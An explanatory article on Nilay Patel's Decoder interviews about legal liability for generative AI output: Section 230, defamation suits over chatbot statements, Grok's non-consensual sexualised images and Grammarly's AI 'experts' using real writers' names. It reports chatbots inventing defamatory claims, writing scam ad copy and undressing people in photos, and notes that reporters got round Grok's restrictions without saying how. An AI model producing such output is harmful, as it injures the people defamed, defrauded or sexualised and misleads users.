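# Nilay Patel on AI regulation, liability and Section 230 for AI output

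## Patel, Decoder and the law on who answers for a chatbot's words

Nilay Patel, a former lawyer, edits The Verge, Vox Media's technology news site, and hosts its interview podcast, Decoder. Since 2023 he has asked executives, politicians and legal experts who should be legally responsible for what generative AI produces. In the United States, the answer depends partly on Section 230, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress wrote it with users' posts in mind. The law is hard to apply to AI output (the text, images or other material a generative system produces in response to a prompt) because it is often hard to say who, other than the service, provided the information.

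Patel studied political science at the University of Chicago and then law at the University of Wisconsin, according to IAPP's biography *Nilay Patel*. He practised at Saper Law Offices in Chicago, where, he told Poynter (2013), he spent much of his time advising students accused of illegal file-sharing to settle, typically for $5,000. "You don't get to win. You barely get to fight," he said. He was already writing for the technology site Engadget, and in 2008 he left the law to work there full-time. He later moved to The Verge, which launched in November 2011. In a September 2023 interview with the former prosecutor Preet Bharara for CAFE, he called himself "a failed copyright lawyer". Section 230 expressly does not apply to copyright, so Patel's views on the statute come from his legal training and long coverage of the technology industry rather than from litigating it.

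The Verge describes Decoder as a show about "big ideas" and "other problems", with guests from business and government. Patel tends to begin questions with a long premise, which he sometimes believes and sometimes uses only to test the guest, so his exact wording matters.

### The 26 words

*Does Section 230 Protect AI?* (Brown, 2026) quotes in full the 26-word sentence at the center of Section 230. The sentence protects a "provider or user of an interactive computer service", a phrase broad enough to include Instagram, a search engine or a newspaper's comment section. Courts may not treat that provider "as the publisher or speaker" of certain information. This matters because defamation law, which covers false statements of fact that damage a reputation, generally holds a publisher responsible for a libel along with its author. The protection applies only to information "provided by another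 information content provider".

Congress defined an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a single sentence can have two providers. If the service is one of them, the information did not come only from "another" provider, and the service loses the protection. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court for Northern California used this reasoning in March 2026 when he wrote that if Meta was sufficiently involved in creating certain fraudulent ads, the ads "were also provided by Meta". The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) excerpts the decision at length.

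Courts read "in part" somewhat narrowly, though. They ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, so cropping a photograph or fixing a post's formatting generally doesn't count, even if it helps develop the content in a thin sense. Most of the argument about chatbots is over how to apply that test.

Patel explained the ordinary case in *A jury says Meta and Google hurt a kid. What now?*, the 2 April 2026 episode of The Verge's Decoder, which followed two jury verdicts against social media companies. One of his guests was Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer and co-hosts a rival podcast, Hard Fork. Patel imagined posting on Instagram that Newton is horrible and that Hard Fork should be illegal. Newton, he said, "can sue me, but you can't sue Instagram". The joke is opinion, so a real defamation suit would need a false factual claim, such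 as an accusation of fraud. Patel would be the post's information content provider because he wrote it, while Instagram would only have carried it.

The case changes if someone asks Meta's chatbot who Casey Newton is and the system generates a sentence saying he was convicted of fraud. The words and the injury are the same as if Patel had posted them, but Patel wrote nothing, and the user asked an innocent question. If no website ever made the accusation either, Meta cannot point to another provider of it. Newton, who could have sued Patel over the post, then has nobody to sue but Meta.

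Patel leans towards treating such output as the company's own. Later in the April episode he said of AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its search results, "that is probably Google's speech", even though Google synthesises it from what millions of other people have written. He said this in passing, before asking whether any proposed reform dealt with the problem. But it matches what he had said earlier about a Snapchat filter that displayed a driver's speed. He considered the reading Snapchat's speech because Snapchat generated it, whereas he saw autoplay and infinite scroll as ways of managing other people's speech.

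None of this makes Patel an opponent of Section 230. He told Newton he had thought for about 20 years that tearing it down would be bad. He then wondered aloud why he still had to defend it, since the competitive market in content filters that its drafters hoped for had never appeared.

### The company's speech, or a rearrangement of other people's?

Section 230's two authors have both addressed AI. In Marketplace's *Section 230 co-author says the law doesn't protect AI chatbots* (2023), Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman, said the protection ends at artificial intelligence. He relied on the law's text in a remark to The Washington Post that Reason reprinted, saying that a service can claim immunity only if it had no hand in the "creation or development" of the disputed material, and that ChatGPT creates content. Senator Ron Wyden sounds more cautious, at least as Lauren Feiner, The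 Verge's senior policy reporter, relayed his position to Patel in April. She said Wyden has said that AI outputs "aren't necessarily protected". Judges aren't bound by what the two men say decades after the vote, but their reading is consistent with the law's text.

An obvious objection to Cox's formula is that, applied strictly, it would strip protection from tools that courts have long protected. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a review of the cases by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites two federal appeals decisions from 2019, *Force v. Facebook* and *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software*. In both, judges protected algorithms that selected and recommended users' material because they considered the tools neutral as to content. A language model also works on other people's material, so its defenders think the same reasoning extends to it. Cox's side thinks a language model does something different,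 because a recommendation algorithm leaves each post as its author wrote it.

Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made the fullest early case that Section 230 covers AI output in Techdirt in 2023. According to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*, she argued that output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide", so users should be liable. She conceded that a company would find this hard to prove in court, partly because it would have to explain the technology to judges.

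Her argument is strongest when the user asks for the lie. If a man tells a chatbot to write a convincing post accusing his neighbour of theft, he supplies the accusation and the model supplies the prose. The argument is much weaker for the innocent question about Newton, where the user supplied only a name. Cases between these two are also difficult. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) observes that neither the user nor the chatbot is easily the sole speaker. Under the statute's "in whole or in part" wording, a company that shares authorship of the unlawful part loses its protection.

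A second version of the rearrangement argument attributes the output to sources rather than users, because the model restates what is already on the web. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers it with *Wolf River*, a suit alleging that a Google AI Overview made claims about a company that were published nowhere else online, and cited pages that did not contain them. The author's firm represents another plaintiff suing Google over AI output, so this is advocacy, but the factual point is hard to dispute if the allegation is true, because an invented claim has no earlier author. The argument for Section 230 coverage is more plausible when a summary faithfully repeats a newspaper's mistake.

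### US rulings up to autumn 2026

Seeborg's March decision in *Bouck v. Meta* is the closest thing to a test. The plaintiffs had lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which scammers talk up a nearly worthless stock and then sell to the buyers they attract. Ads on Facebook and Instagram had led the plaintiffs to WhatsApp groups run by the scammers. They alleged that the scammers built the ads with Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that uses generative AI to write and alter ad text and images. When a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an ad about making 10% a week, it wrote new text promising "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such lines without the scammers' prompting, but wrote that the "language is still the creation of Meta".

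On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about the same sort of scam, under Section 230. The plaintiffs there had complained that Meta's algorithms amplified the ads, but had not alleged that Meta helped write them. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests that *Bouck* can be read to mean that the statute doesn't protect material a model newly creates, but may protect text it copies verbatim from its index or from the user. Another judge in the same district had already held, in *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), that a platform keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses AI to moderate posts.

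*Bouck* is weaker authority than this makes it sound. It concerned an advertising tool, and Seeborg was assuming the plaintiffs' allegations were true. In June he dismissed the case. He reasoned that if Meta had itself made false statements that led people to buy shares, the suit was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute bars plaintiffs from bringing that kind of claim under state law. The theory that had defeated Meta's Section 230 defense therefore ended the case, and no jury or appeals court ever examined it.

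Two courts have ruled on defamation claims about chatbots without relying on Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT had falsely tied a radio host to an embezzlement scheme. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. Quinn Emanuel reports that the court found no reasonable reader would have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings, and that OpenAI's work on reducing errors showed it had not been negligent. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, allowed the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed with a suit against Google. He says its earlier chatbot, Bard, falsely accused him of sexual assault. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Adams wrote of "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided the motion on ordinary precedents. She also declined to dismiss Starbuck's theory that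 Google built a bias against him into the model, although his stated source for it was the chatbot itself.

As of mid-October 2026, no court had decided whether Section 230 covers generative AI output. The Daily Journal article had reported in February that no court had explicitly extended the law to such output, and in August Crowell & Moring still called the question an issue of first impression. On 10 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made the law less useful to companies by ruling that it is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt that the law's whole value lay in ending bad cases as early as possible. An AI company that Section 230 protects may now spend longer in court before that protection takes effect.

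### Munich: "own words"

A German court has gone further than any American one by holding Google directly liable, as the author, for statements in its AI Overviews. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I granted a preliminary injunction against Google over overviews about a publishing house and its subsidiary. For searches that included words such as "scam", the overviews described the two as "known for dubious business practices", according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. The system had confused them with other companies. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as unusual.

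PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: the overviews use their own wording, they contained claims found in no source, and treating them like search results would leave victims with no legal remedy. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It repeated the rearrangement argument in public, telling The Decoder, a news site unconnected with Patel's podcast, that the overviews are designed to "reflect" what is already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not final when *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reported it in June.

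The judgment has no force in the United States, and Germany has no Section 230. Its first two reasons would carry over easily, because they bear on whether the words came from "another information content provider". The third would be harder to apply, because American courts have used Section 230 to dismiss claims by badly injured people even when the platform was the only defendant worth suing. In those cases, though, a person had written the offending words and could still be held liable. Patel's Instagram example depends on there being such a person.

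### The First Amendment as a separate defence

A company that loses Section 230 protection can still win its case. As Feiner told Patel in April, the statute is a procedural tool for stopping lawsuits, and the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech usually decides them in the end. It protects opinion and requires a public figure who sues for defamation to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. This is hard to prove against a company whose software generated the statement without any employee seeing it. The First Amendment also makes an order like Munich's unlikely in the United States, since American judges are very reluctant to forbid speech before a trial.

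OpenAI won *Walters* without invoking Section 230. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* infers that the company saw no reason to risk a ruling that might damage both its Section 230 and First Amendment protections. The two defenses can conflict, because Section 230 requires the company to show that the words came from somebody else, while its most natural First Amendment argument is that the output is its own expression. A company can sometimes hold both positions, because the Supreme Court treated curating other people's posts as a form of expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). But a few weeks later, in *Anderson v. TikTok*, a federal appeals court used that reasoning against a platform, concluding that if TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, Section 230 did not cover them.

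Plaintiffs have started to attack the First Amendment defence by denying that they are suing over speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought after a teenager's suicide, the family argued that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. She responded in October 2026 that the company cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

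## Grok's sexual images and the reach of Section 230

In December 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs inside the social network X, began undressing people in photographs when users asked. A user who saw a woman's photograph in a post could reply with an instruction such as "@grok put her in a bikini", and Grok would alter the picture and post the result in the thread. According to Lawfare, the woman got a notification each time. Fortune (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January.

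*Why nobody's stopping Grok*, the 22 January 2026 episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, was devoted to the scandal. Patel's guest was Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI who studies child safety online. He called Grok a "one-click harassment machine" and said someone should be able to do something about it. By then X had announced several restrictions, and Verge reporters had got round most of them. After X said the feature would stop working in the UK, a reporter there could still use it with a trivial workaround. Patel concluded that Musk wanted Grok to be able to make these pictures.

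Much of his argument depends on the process being "one-click". People have long used Photoshop to fake nude pictures of celebrities, he said, but someone had to do the work, and mostly shady websites carried the results. Pfefferkorn had found a similar chain in her research on AI-generated child abuse imagery. Someone might see an advert for a "nudify" app on Instagram, download the app from an app store, feed it a photo and share the result on Snapchat or Telegram. Each company in that chain had a chance to interrupt it, whereas Grok and X put nearly the whole chain inside one business.

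### The request, the image and the post

The user who types the instruction is the easiest person to blame. Pfefferkorn's account suggests that, depending on the picture, the user may have committed a federal crime or broken a state law on non-consensual intimate images. The victim may also have older civil claims, such as intentional infliction of emotional distress or false light, which covers offensive and misleading portrayals. Section 230 is unlikely to help the user. It protects users as well as services, but only for information someone else provided, and a person who requested a picture would struggle to deny helping to develop it.

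xAI has gone after a user itself. In July 2026 the company, already a defendant over sexual images of children made with Grok, sued a user over the same problem, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). For victims, though, suing users one at a time is slow and often fruitless. Pfefferkorn pointed out that even a woman who has saved the account name, the image and the timestamp may find it hard to hold that person to account, and may not get much of a remedy. She thought this was why many people now look to the companies.

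Patel's question to her about the images showed his leaning. He said xAI "is the party that is generating and publishing the images" and asked whether it was therefore responsible for them. She replied that Section 230 doesn't bar claims where a platform generates the content or contributes to what makes it illegal, but that courts had not settled how this applies to generative AI.

xAI's best answer would be that the user chose the photograph and asked for the bikini. That answer is stronger here than it was for the innocent question about Casey Newton, because the user wants the harm. But the scammers who prompted Meta's advertising tool wanted the harm too, and Judge Seeborg still treated the tool's wording as Meta's creation. By the same reasoning the altered body would be xAI's creation, since the alteration is what makes the picture objectionable and the user didn't draw it.

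Section 230 normally protects platforms most strongly when they distribute other people's content. If someone makes a picture with another company's app and uploads it to X, X can say that another person provided it. When Grok posts a picture in a reply, the maker and the host belong to the same company, and no outsider has uploaded the finished picture. A copy that a user later reposts is harder to classify, because the user decided to post it but a plaintiff could still argue that xAI helped create it.

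Pfefferkorn predicted in January that the Grok affair would lead to a ruling on whether Section 230 covers AI output, probably within the year. By mid-October, no court had ruled on the question.

### Federal crimes and the right to sue

Section 230 has never blocked federal criminal prosecutions, so the Justice Department can pursue xAI or X if one of Grok's images breaks federal criminal law. Pfefferkorn named two possible grounds. The older is a law from about three decades ago against using a computer to turn a real child's picture into a sexually explicit one. Several appeals courts have held that the First Amendment doesn't protect these altered pictures, although Supreme Court precedent protects wholly virtual images unless they are obscene, because making them harms no real child.

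The newer law is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It criminalizes publishing, or threatening to publish, non-consensual intimate images of adults or children, whether photographed or generated. Pfefferkorn warned that the act's definition of such images generally requires nudity, so many of the bikini pictures may fall outside it. She also thought it was an open question whether a bikini picture of a child would count as sexually explicit under the older law.

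The only Justice Department statement she had seen promised to pursue people who produce or possess AI-generated child abuse material. It was aimed at users rather than xAI. She wanted Congress to question xAI and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives platforms' reports of such material. The number of reports xAI had filed since Christmas would give some idea of how much of Grok's output xAI itself considered illegal.

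The Take It Down Act also requires platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's complaint. Congress gave them until May 2026 to comply, so the duty now applies to X. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is responsible for enforcing it, but Trump had fired the agency's Democratic members. Pfefferkorn couldn't tell whether the two remaining members would defer to Musk or use the law in a wider campaign against legal pornography. In Spitfire News' *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?*, the law professor Mary Anne Franks expected the FTC never to use the law against the worst offenders, and she considered X one of them.

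The Act doesn't let victims sue. In January the Senate quickly passed the Defiance Act, a bill that would let people sue over non-consensual deepfakes of themselves. The bill would help most against the people who make and share the pictures. xAI could still raise a Section 230 defence if a victim sued it, because the exception for federal criminal law doesn't cover private claims. By late 2026 there was no clear public sign that the House had passed the bill, or that the FTC had used its removal powers against X.

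Patel thought people who rushed to call everything on Grok child abuse material were missing part of the problem. When a woman posts on X and a stranger replies by telling Grok to put her in a bikini, the resulting picture would normally be protected speech, but Patel called this "a kind of violence." He said the law had no language for it. Pfefferkorn disagreed, because state legislatures had spent years passing laws on intimate images and the privacy torts were even older. She thought the main difficulty was getting a useful remedy from anyone.

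### Ashley St. Clair and the other plaintiffs

News of the best-known lawsuit broke while Patel and Pfefferkorn were recording on 15 January. Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political strategist who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York. According to an AP report in Newsday, she alleges that users had Grok alter a photo of her, fully dressed at 14, to show her in a bikini. St. Clair, who is Jewish, says another image put her in a bikini covered with swastikas.

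Her complaint makes two arguments, either of which could be enough to defeat a Section 230 defence. The first is a product-design claim that Grok is "unreasonably dangerous as designed", which focuses on how xAI built the system. The second is that material Grok generates and publishes "is xAI's own creation", as The Verge Today (2026) reports, and so was not provided by a third party. Patel observed that Section 230 had usually defeated such suits, and asked whether she had a chance. Pfefferkorn said it would depend on the court, the judge and the arguments, though some design claims against social media companies had survived early attempts to dismiss them.

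The reported rulings since then have concerned where to hear the case. xAI countersued St. Clair in Texas, saying that its terms of service required her to bring any dispute there. She called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). In July a federal judge in New York refused to delay the transfer of her own suit to Texas while she challenged the transfer on appeal, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). Mealey's also reported that the court had denied her a temporary restraining order in January. In August xAI was still asking the Texas court to let the countersuit proceed.

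A class action against xAI was filed eight days after Pfefferkorn wondered aloud why nobody had brought one. The complaint, in federal court in Northern California, accuses xAI of leaving out safeguards despite knowing the danger to women and girls, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). xAI has tried to move the California litigation to Texas as well. In late September a judge refused to pause or transfer a proposed class action over the deepfakes, Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

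In November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, into which Musk has merged xAI. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes these as the first state lawsuits against the company. They may produce a Section 230 ruling sooner than St. Clair's case, because a state suing on behalf of its residents has a good argument that X's terms of service don't require it to litigate in Texas. But the states can't rely on Section 230's exception for criminal enforcement, which covers only federal law.

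Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology itself. xAI asked a federal court to block the law, and in early September a judge refused, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of equities favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Such a ruling leaves the law in force without finally deciding whether it is constitutional. Mike Masnick, a critic of Musk, had argued in Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) that Minnesota hadn't drafted the law narrowly enough. Pfefferkorn had similarly objected in January that a Minnesota bill would have accidentally outlawed all AI-generated pornography, even if it was consensual.

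### Apple, Google and the end of good faith

Some of Patel's harshest criticism in the Grok episode was of Apple and Google. He said their app stores prohibit apps that make non-consensual sexual images, so either company could have removed X and Grok under its own rules. Neither had done so or answered The Verge's requests for comment. When Pfefferkorn brought up a Verge headline calling chief executives Tim Cook and Sundar Pichai cowards, Patel stood by it.

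His reasoning came from antitrust law. Apple in particular has defended its control of iPhone apps for years by saying it needs that control to keep users safe. Patel argued that if Apple won't use it against Grok, it gives its opponents evidence that safety isn't the real reason, and the Justice Department already has an antitrust case against the company. Pfefferkorn added that the app stores had removed legal apps for reporting the movements of immigration agents. She also asked why the stores should take a cut of what people pay for a service that makes these images.

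She also found her own side's position awkward. Three Democratic senators had written to the companies urging them to remove the apps, and critics of government pressure on private speech would once have objected to such a letter. Patel was less sure about also targeting payment companies such as Visa and Mastercard, and wondered whether they were too far removed from the images for that to be fair.

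Patel saw the scandal as part of a longer decline in content moderation. In his introduction, which The Verge also published as text, he put the high point around 2021, when spreading covid misinformation or election lies, or inciting a mob at the Capitol, could get someone banned from most major platforms, "even if you were the president of the United States". He considers that period over. He later told Pfefferkorn that other companies had given up responsibility for what they carry, while X and Grok were actively thwarting anyone who tried to impose it, and asked whether the trend would reverse. She expected companies' efforts to rise and fall with politics, but said the public could no longer count on them to see safety teams as more than a cost.

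Patel also contrasted the response to Grok with *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 Supreme Court decision that let states require age checks for online pornography. He didn't think much of the decision, but he read it as the court deciding that children's access to pornography was bad enough to justify a flawed remedy. He couldn't understand why so few people in power felt the same urgency about Grok.

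### Design claims and the March verdicts

St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, has been making product-design arguments for nearly a decade. In 2017 her client Matthew Herrick sued the dating app Grindr after a former boyfriend used fake profiles to send hundreds of strangers to his home. Goldberg argued that the app was defective because it couldn't stop this. The courts treated the case as a complaint about another user's posts, and she "lost every appeal", she says in OPB's *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era* (2026).

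Newton told Patel in the April episode that things changed with *Lemmon v. Snap*, the case about Snapchat's speed filter. The plaintiffs said Snap had built a feature that encouraged people to drive dangerously, so their claim didn't depend on anyone's post. Lawyers then looked for other features the companies had built, and identified infinite scroll, autoplay and overnight notifications. The plaintiffs respond to Section 230 by arguing that a company's duty to make a safe product is separate from any duty it has as a publisher, and that it could switch off autoplay without deleting any videos.

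On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had been negligent in designing Instagram and YouTube, and that this was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman called Kaley. She won $6 million, with Meta responsible for 70%, according to Tech Brew's *What will social media look like in the future?* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial, and over 2,000 similar suits were pending. The New Mexico verdict against Meta the day before was instead based on the claim that the company had misled people about how safe its platforms were.

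Patel had expected any jury hearing such a case to be sympathetic, because nearly everyone has had bad experiences with these apps. He was much less certain about the law. He said in his introduction that an empty feed wouldn't be a compelling product, "let alone a negligently defective one". He summarised the view of Masnick and the journalist Taylor Lorenz that nobody can separate the product from the speech it delivers, and added, "There's a part of me that buys this."

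Masnick argues in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* that a lawyer can now call almost any editorial choice a defect, including the order in which posts appear. In his view, this cancels Section 230 as effectively as a repeal would, though Congress never voted for one. Newton thinks Masnick's argument goes too far. He asked Patel why infinite scroll should count as speech at all, and compared the changes plaintiffs want to requiring Ford to install seatbelts.

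The seatbelt comparison works well for autoplay but badly for recommendations, which Newton himself suspects do the most damage. He described a teenager who searches for one video about getting thin and ends up in a feed full of eating-disorder content. Much of the harm in that example comes from the videos themselves, most of which are probably lawful. A company that has to pay for the harm may find it cheapest to remove anything related to eating disorders, including posts by people describing their recovery.

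Patel expected that if nobody could identify the harmful feature, states would pass laws against particular kinds of content and defend them as "narrowly tailored" to a "compelling" interest, the test for most laws that restrict speech based on its content. He thought this would be as bad as giving Brendan Carr, the broadcasting regulator, unrestrained power over speech. He also did not see why the verdicts were, as Senator Josh Hawley had claimed, a reason to repeal Section 230, since platforms liable for every post would take more posts down. He preferred a federal privacy law, a requirement that platforms explain their recommendations, and a duty to research harms and publish the results, though he admitted he was "just describing Europe."

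He did not say in either episode whether St. Clair's design claim should succeed. His April doubts apply less strongly to it than to the case against Instagram, because a court order to stop Grok from undressing real people in images wouldn't require X to remove anything its users had written or photographed. The order would still block some lawful images, and a satirist who wanted to show a politician in a swimsuit might fairly object.

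The Los Angeles verdict doesn't bind other courts. EFF, a digital rights group, stresses that appeals courts have yet to rule on how the First Amendment and Section 230 apply. Law professor Eric Goldman expects the companies to argue, among other things, that product liability law was made for physical goods, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*.

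### How long a company must wait to get out

The Ninth Circuit ruled on 10 August that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. The ruling matters mostly because it affects when a company can appeal. In the federal courts, a company that claims immunity from suit can usually appeal at once if a judge rejects the claim, because the immunity is meant to spare it a trial. A company with an ordinary defence generally has to wait for a final judgment, so it may go through years of document requests, testimony and perhaps a trial before an appeals court rules that Section 230 protected it from the start.

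Masnick objects to the ruling because of this delay, and he made much the same point about the March verdicts under the heading "The Trial Is the Punishment". Meta can easily afford its $4.2 million share of the Los Angeles award. A small forum might not survive the legal bills for a case it would eventually win, and might delete lawful posts to avoid being sued. But early dismissal also kept Herrick from presenting his evidence about Grindr to a jury. Newton, who still wants Section 230 to exist, told Patel that the outcome "seemed really awful".

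The ruling makes the dispute over venue more important for xAI. It binds federal judges in California, where the proposed class action is going ahead, but not those in Texas, who follow a different appeals court.

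## Superhuman's AI versions of writers and how Patel questions executives

In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, a feature that gave subscribers AI-written editing advice under the names of well-known writers. Grammarly had not asked the writers, who included Patel. He was unusually well placed to complain, because Shishir Mehrotra, chief executive of Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, had already agreed to come on Decoder for a general conversation about AI and creativity.

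### From launch to lawsuit

The investigative journalist Julia Angwin gives the fullest description of the feature in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the complaint she filed in federal court in Manhattan on 11 March. Grammarly offered the tool to customers paying $12 a month. When a customer submitted a draft, the screen showed that Grammarly was "finding experts to review your piece" and then, for example, "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short biography that misspelled Pulitzer. Her name appeared beside passages with notes such as "Lead with personal stake". Clicking a note showed a longer suggestion, which Grammarly said she had "inspired", and a button that inserted sample wording into the draft.

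Angwin objected to the quality of the edits as well as the lack of consent. They "were making the sentences worse, more complex," she said in LegalReader's *Journalist Sues Grammarly Over “Expert Review” AI Feature* (2026). The other simulated experts included Stephen King and a former member of the Federal Trade Commission. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the tool also simulated academics, some of them dead.

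Grammarly did have a disclaimer that naming an expert did not indicate affiliation or endorsement. Casey Newton, another of the experts used without their consent, wrote in Platformer's *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it* that he found the disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page. Mehrotra later told Patel that the panel itself carried disclosures at the top and bottom.

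Superhuman first responded to the complaints by letting people email to have their names removed, and then withdrew the feature. Patel told Mehrotra that the company had withdrawn it only after Angwin sued. Mehrotra said that was untrue and that the announcement came "well before there was a lawsuit". FlowingData's *Class action lawsuit for Grammarly* (2026) gives the events in Mehrotra's order, but the lawsuit must have come soon after the announcement. On 10 March, the day before Angwin sued, Ryan (2026) was still complaining in *An open letter to Grammarly and other plagiarists, thieves and slop merchants* that companies like Grammarly left it to the people they had harmed to stop them.

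She wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent, a group she estimates at hundreds of people or more. She seeks damages, the company's profits from the feature and an order against further violations. The $5 million figure in news reports is the threshold for bringing this kind of class action in federal court, and she has not demanded a specific sum. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John G. Koeltl as the judge and, as of June, listed no coverage after the filing. There seems to have been no reported ruling since.

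### The interview with Mehrotra

Decoder released the interview on 23 March as *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* (2026). After some questions about Superhuman's products, Patel asked Mehrotra how he makes decisions, a question he asks every guest. Mehrotra described a procedure for gathering opinions while avoiding groupthink, and Patel applied it to Expert Review. "You do not have our permission to use our names to do this," he said. He added that the check marks beside the names suggested the arrangement was official.

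Mehrotra apologised. He called Expert Review a bad feature that hardly anyone had used, and said a product manager and a couple of engineers had created it. He never addressed the check marks. Patel asked whether nobody in a company of about 1,500 people had mentioned that using people's names without permission would make them angry. Mehrotra answered by explaining the team's motives. He said people already ask ChatGPT what someone they admire would think of their writing, and authors had told him they wanted a lasting connection with readers.

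Patel then asked how much Superhuman should pay him to use his name. Mehrotra replied that people who publish online hope others will use their work and credit them, and that crediting someone requires using their name. He said impersonation was different, and that Expert Review came nowhere near it. Patel asked again, this time about his likeness. "We should not be able to impersonate you, period," Mehrotra said. "We did not." When Patel asked a third time, Mehrotra said Patel would be paid if he built an agent for Superhuman's platform, which has a 70/30 revenue split. He did not name a price for the names Superhuman had already used. *Sloppelgängers*, a critical essay on the interview, makes the fair point that Patel wasn't asking about attribution.

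Patel told Mehrotra that he was responding to the wrong claim. Patel said Angwin's suit relied on New York and California laws against using people's names commercially without consent, and that he hadn't seen Mehrotra address that. Mehrotra said he would leave the legal arguments to the court and repeated that the feature had only credited its sources.

Patel read out an edit generated under his name. The suggestion was to raise the stakes of a headline with "emotional or stakes-based words", and Grammarly described it as inspired by The Vergecast, a podcast he co-hosts. He had never said anything like it in over 15 years of editing. "You just made something up and put my name on it," he told Mehrotra. Mehrotra compared the tool to a commentator who reads someone's work and tells an audience what he concludes from it. Patel answered that everyone understands a commentator's conclusions are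 his own.

Mehrotra had already weakened his own argument by agreeing that nobody can work out a person's editing style from finished articles, because the articles don't show what the editor changed. If that is right, the link to The Vergecast credited a source for something it didn't contain.

### What the law of publicity asks

The right of publicity is a person's right under state law to control commercial use of their name or likeness, and a plaintiff doesn't have to prove impersonation. Under California's common-law version, as Angwin's complaint sets it out, a plaintiff must show that the defendant used their identity without consent, to the defendant's advantage, and caused injury. New York's statute forbids using a living person's name "for advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade" without written consent. A company could violate either law even if a prominent disclaimer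 beside Angwin's name said it wasn't really her.

Patel's correction was therefore right, but Mehrotra had a better objection than the one he kept repeating. He said that counting every reference to a person's work as a use of their name would "break the internet", and noted that Patel had talked about him on a show the week before the interview. Patel replied that Decoder guests must sign a release before the show uses their faces. That covers the interview but not the earlier show.

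Courts deal with the earlier show through exceptions for news and comment. Angwin's complaint quotes *Finger v. Omni Publications*, a 1990 decision by New York's highest court, to explain the purpose of the New York law. The plaintiffs in that case lost. A magazine had illustrated an article about fertility with a photograph of a couple and their six children, and the court held that the picture was sufficiently connected to a newsworthy subject. Superhuman could argue that an honest statement about which writer inspired a suggestion deserves similar latitude. The argument would be stronger if the suggestion reported something the writer had said about editing.

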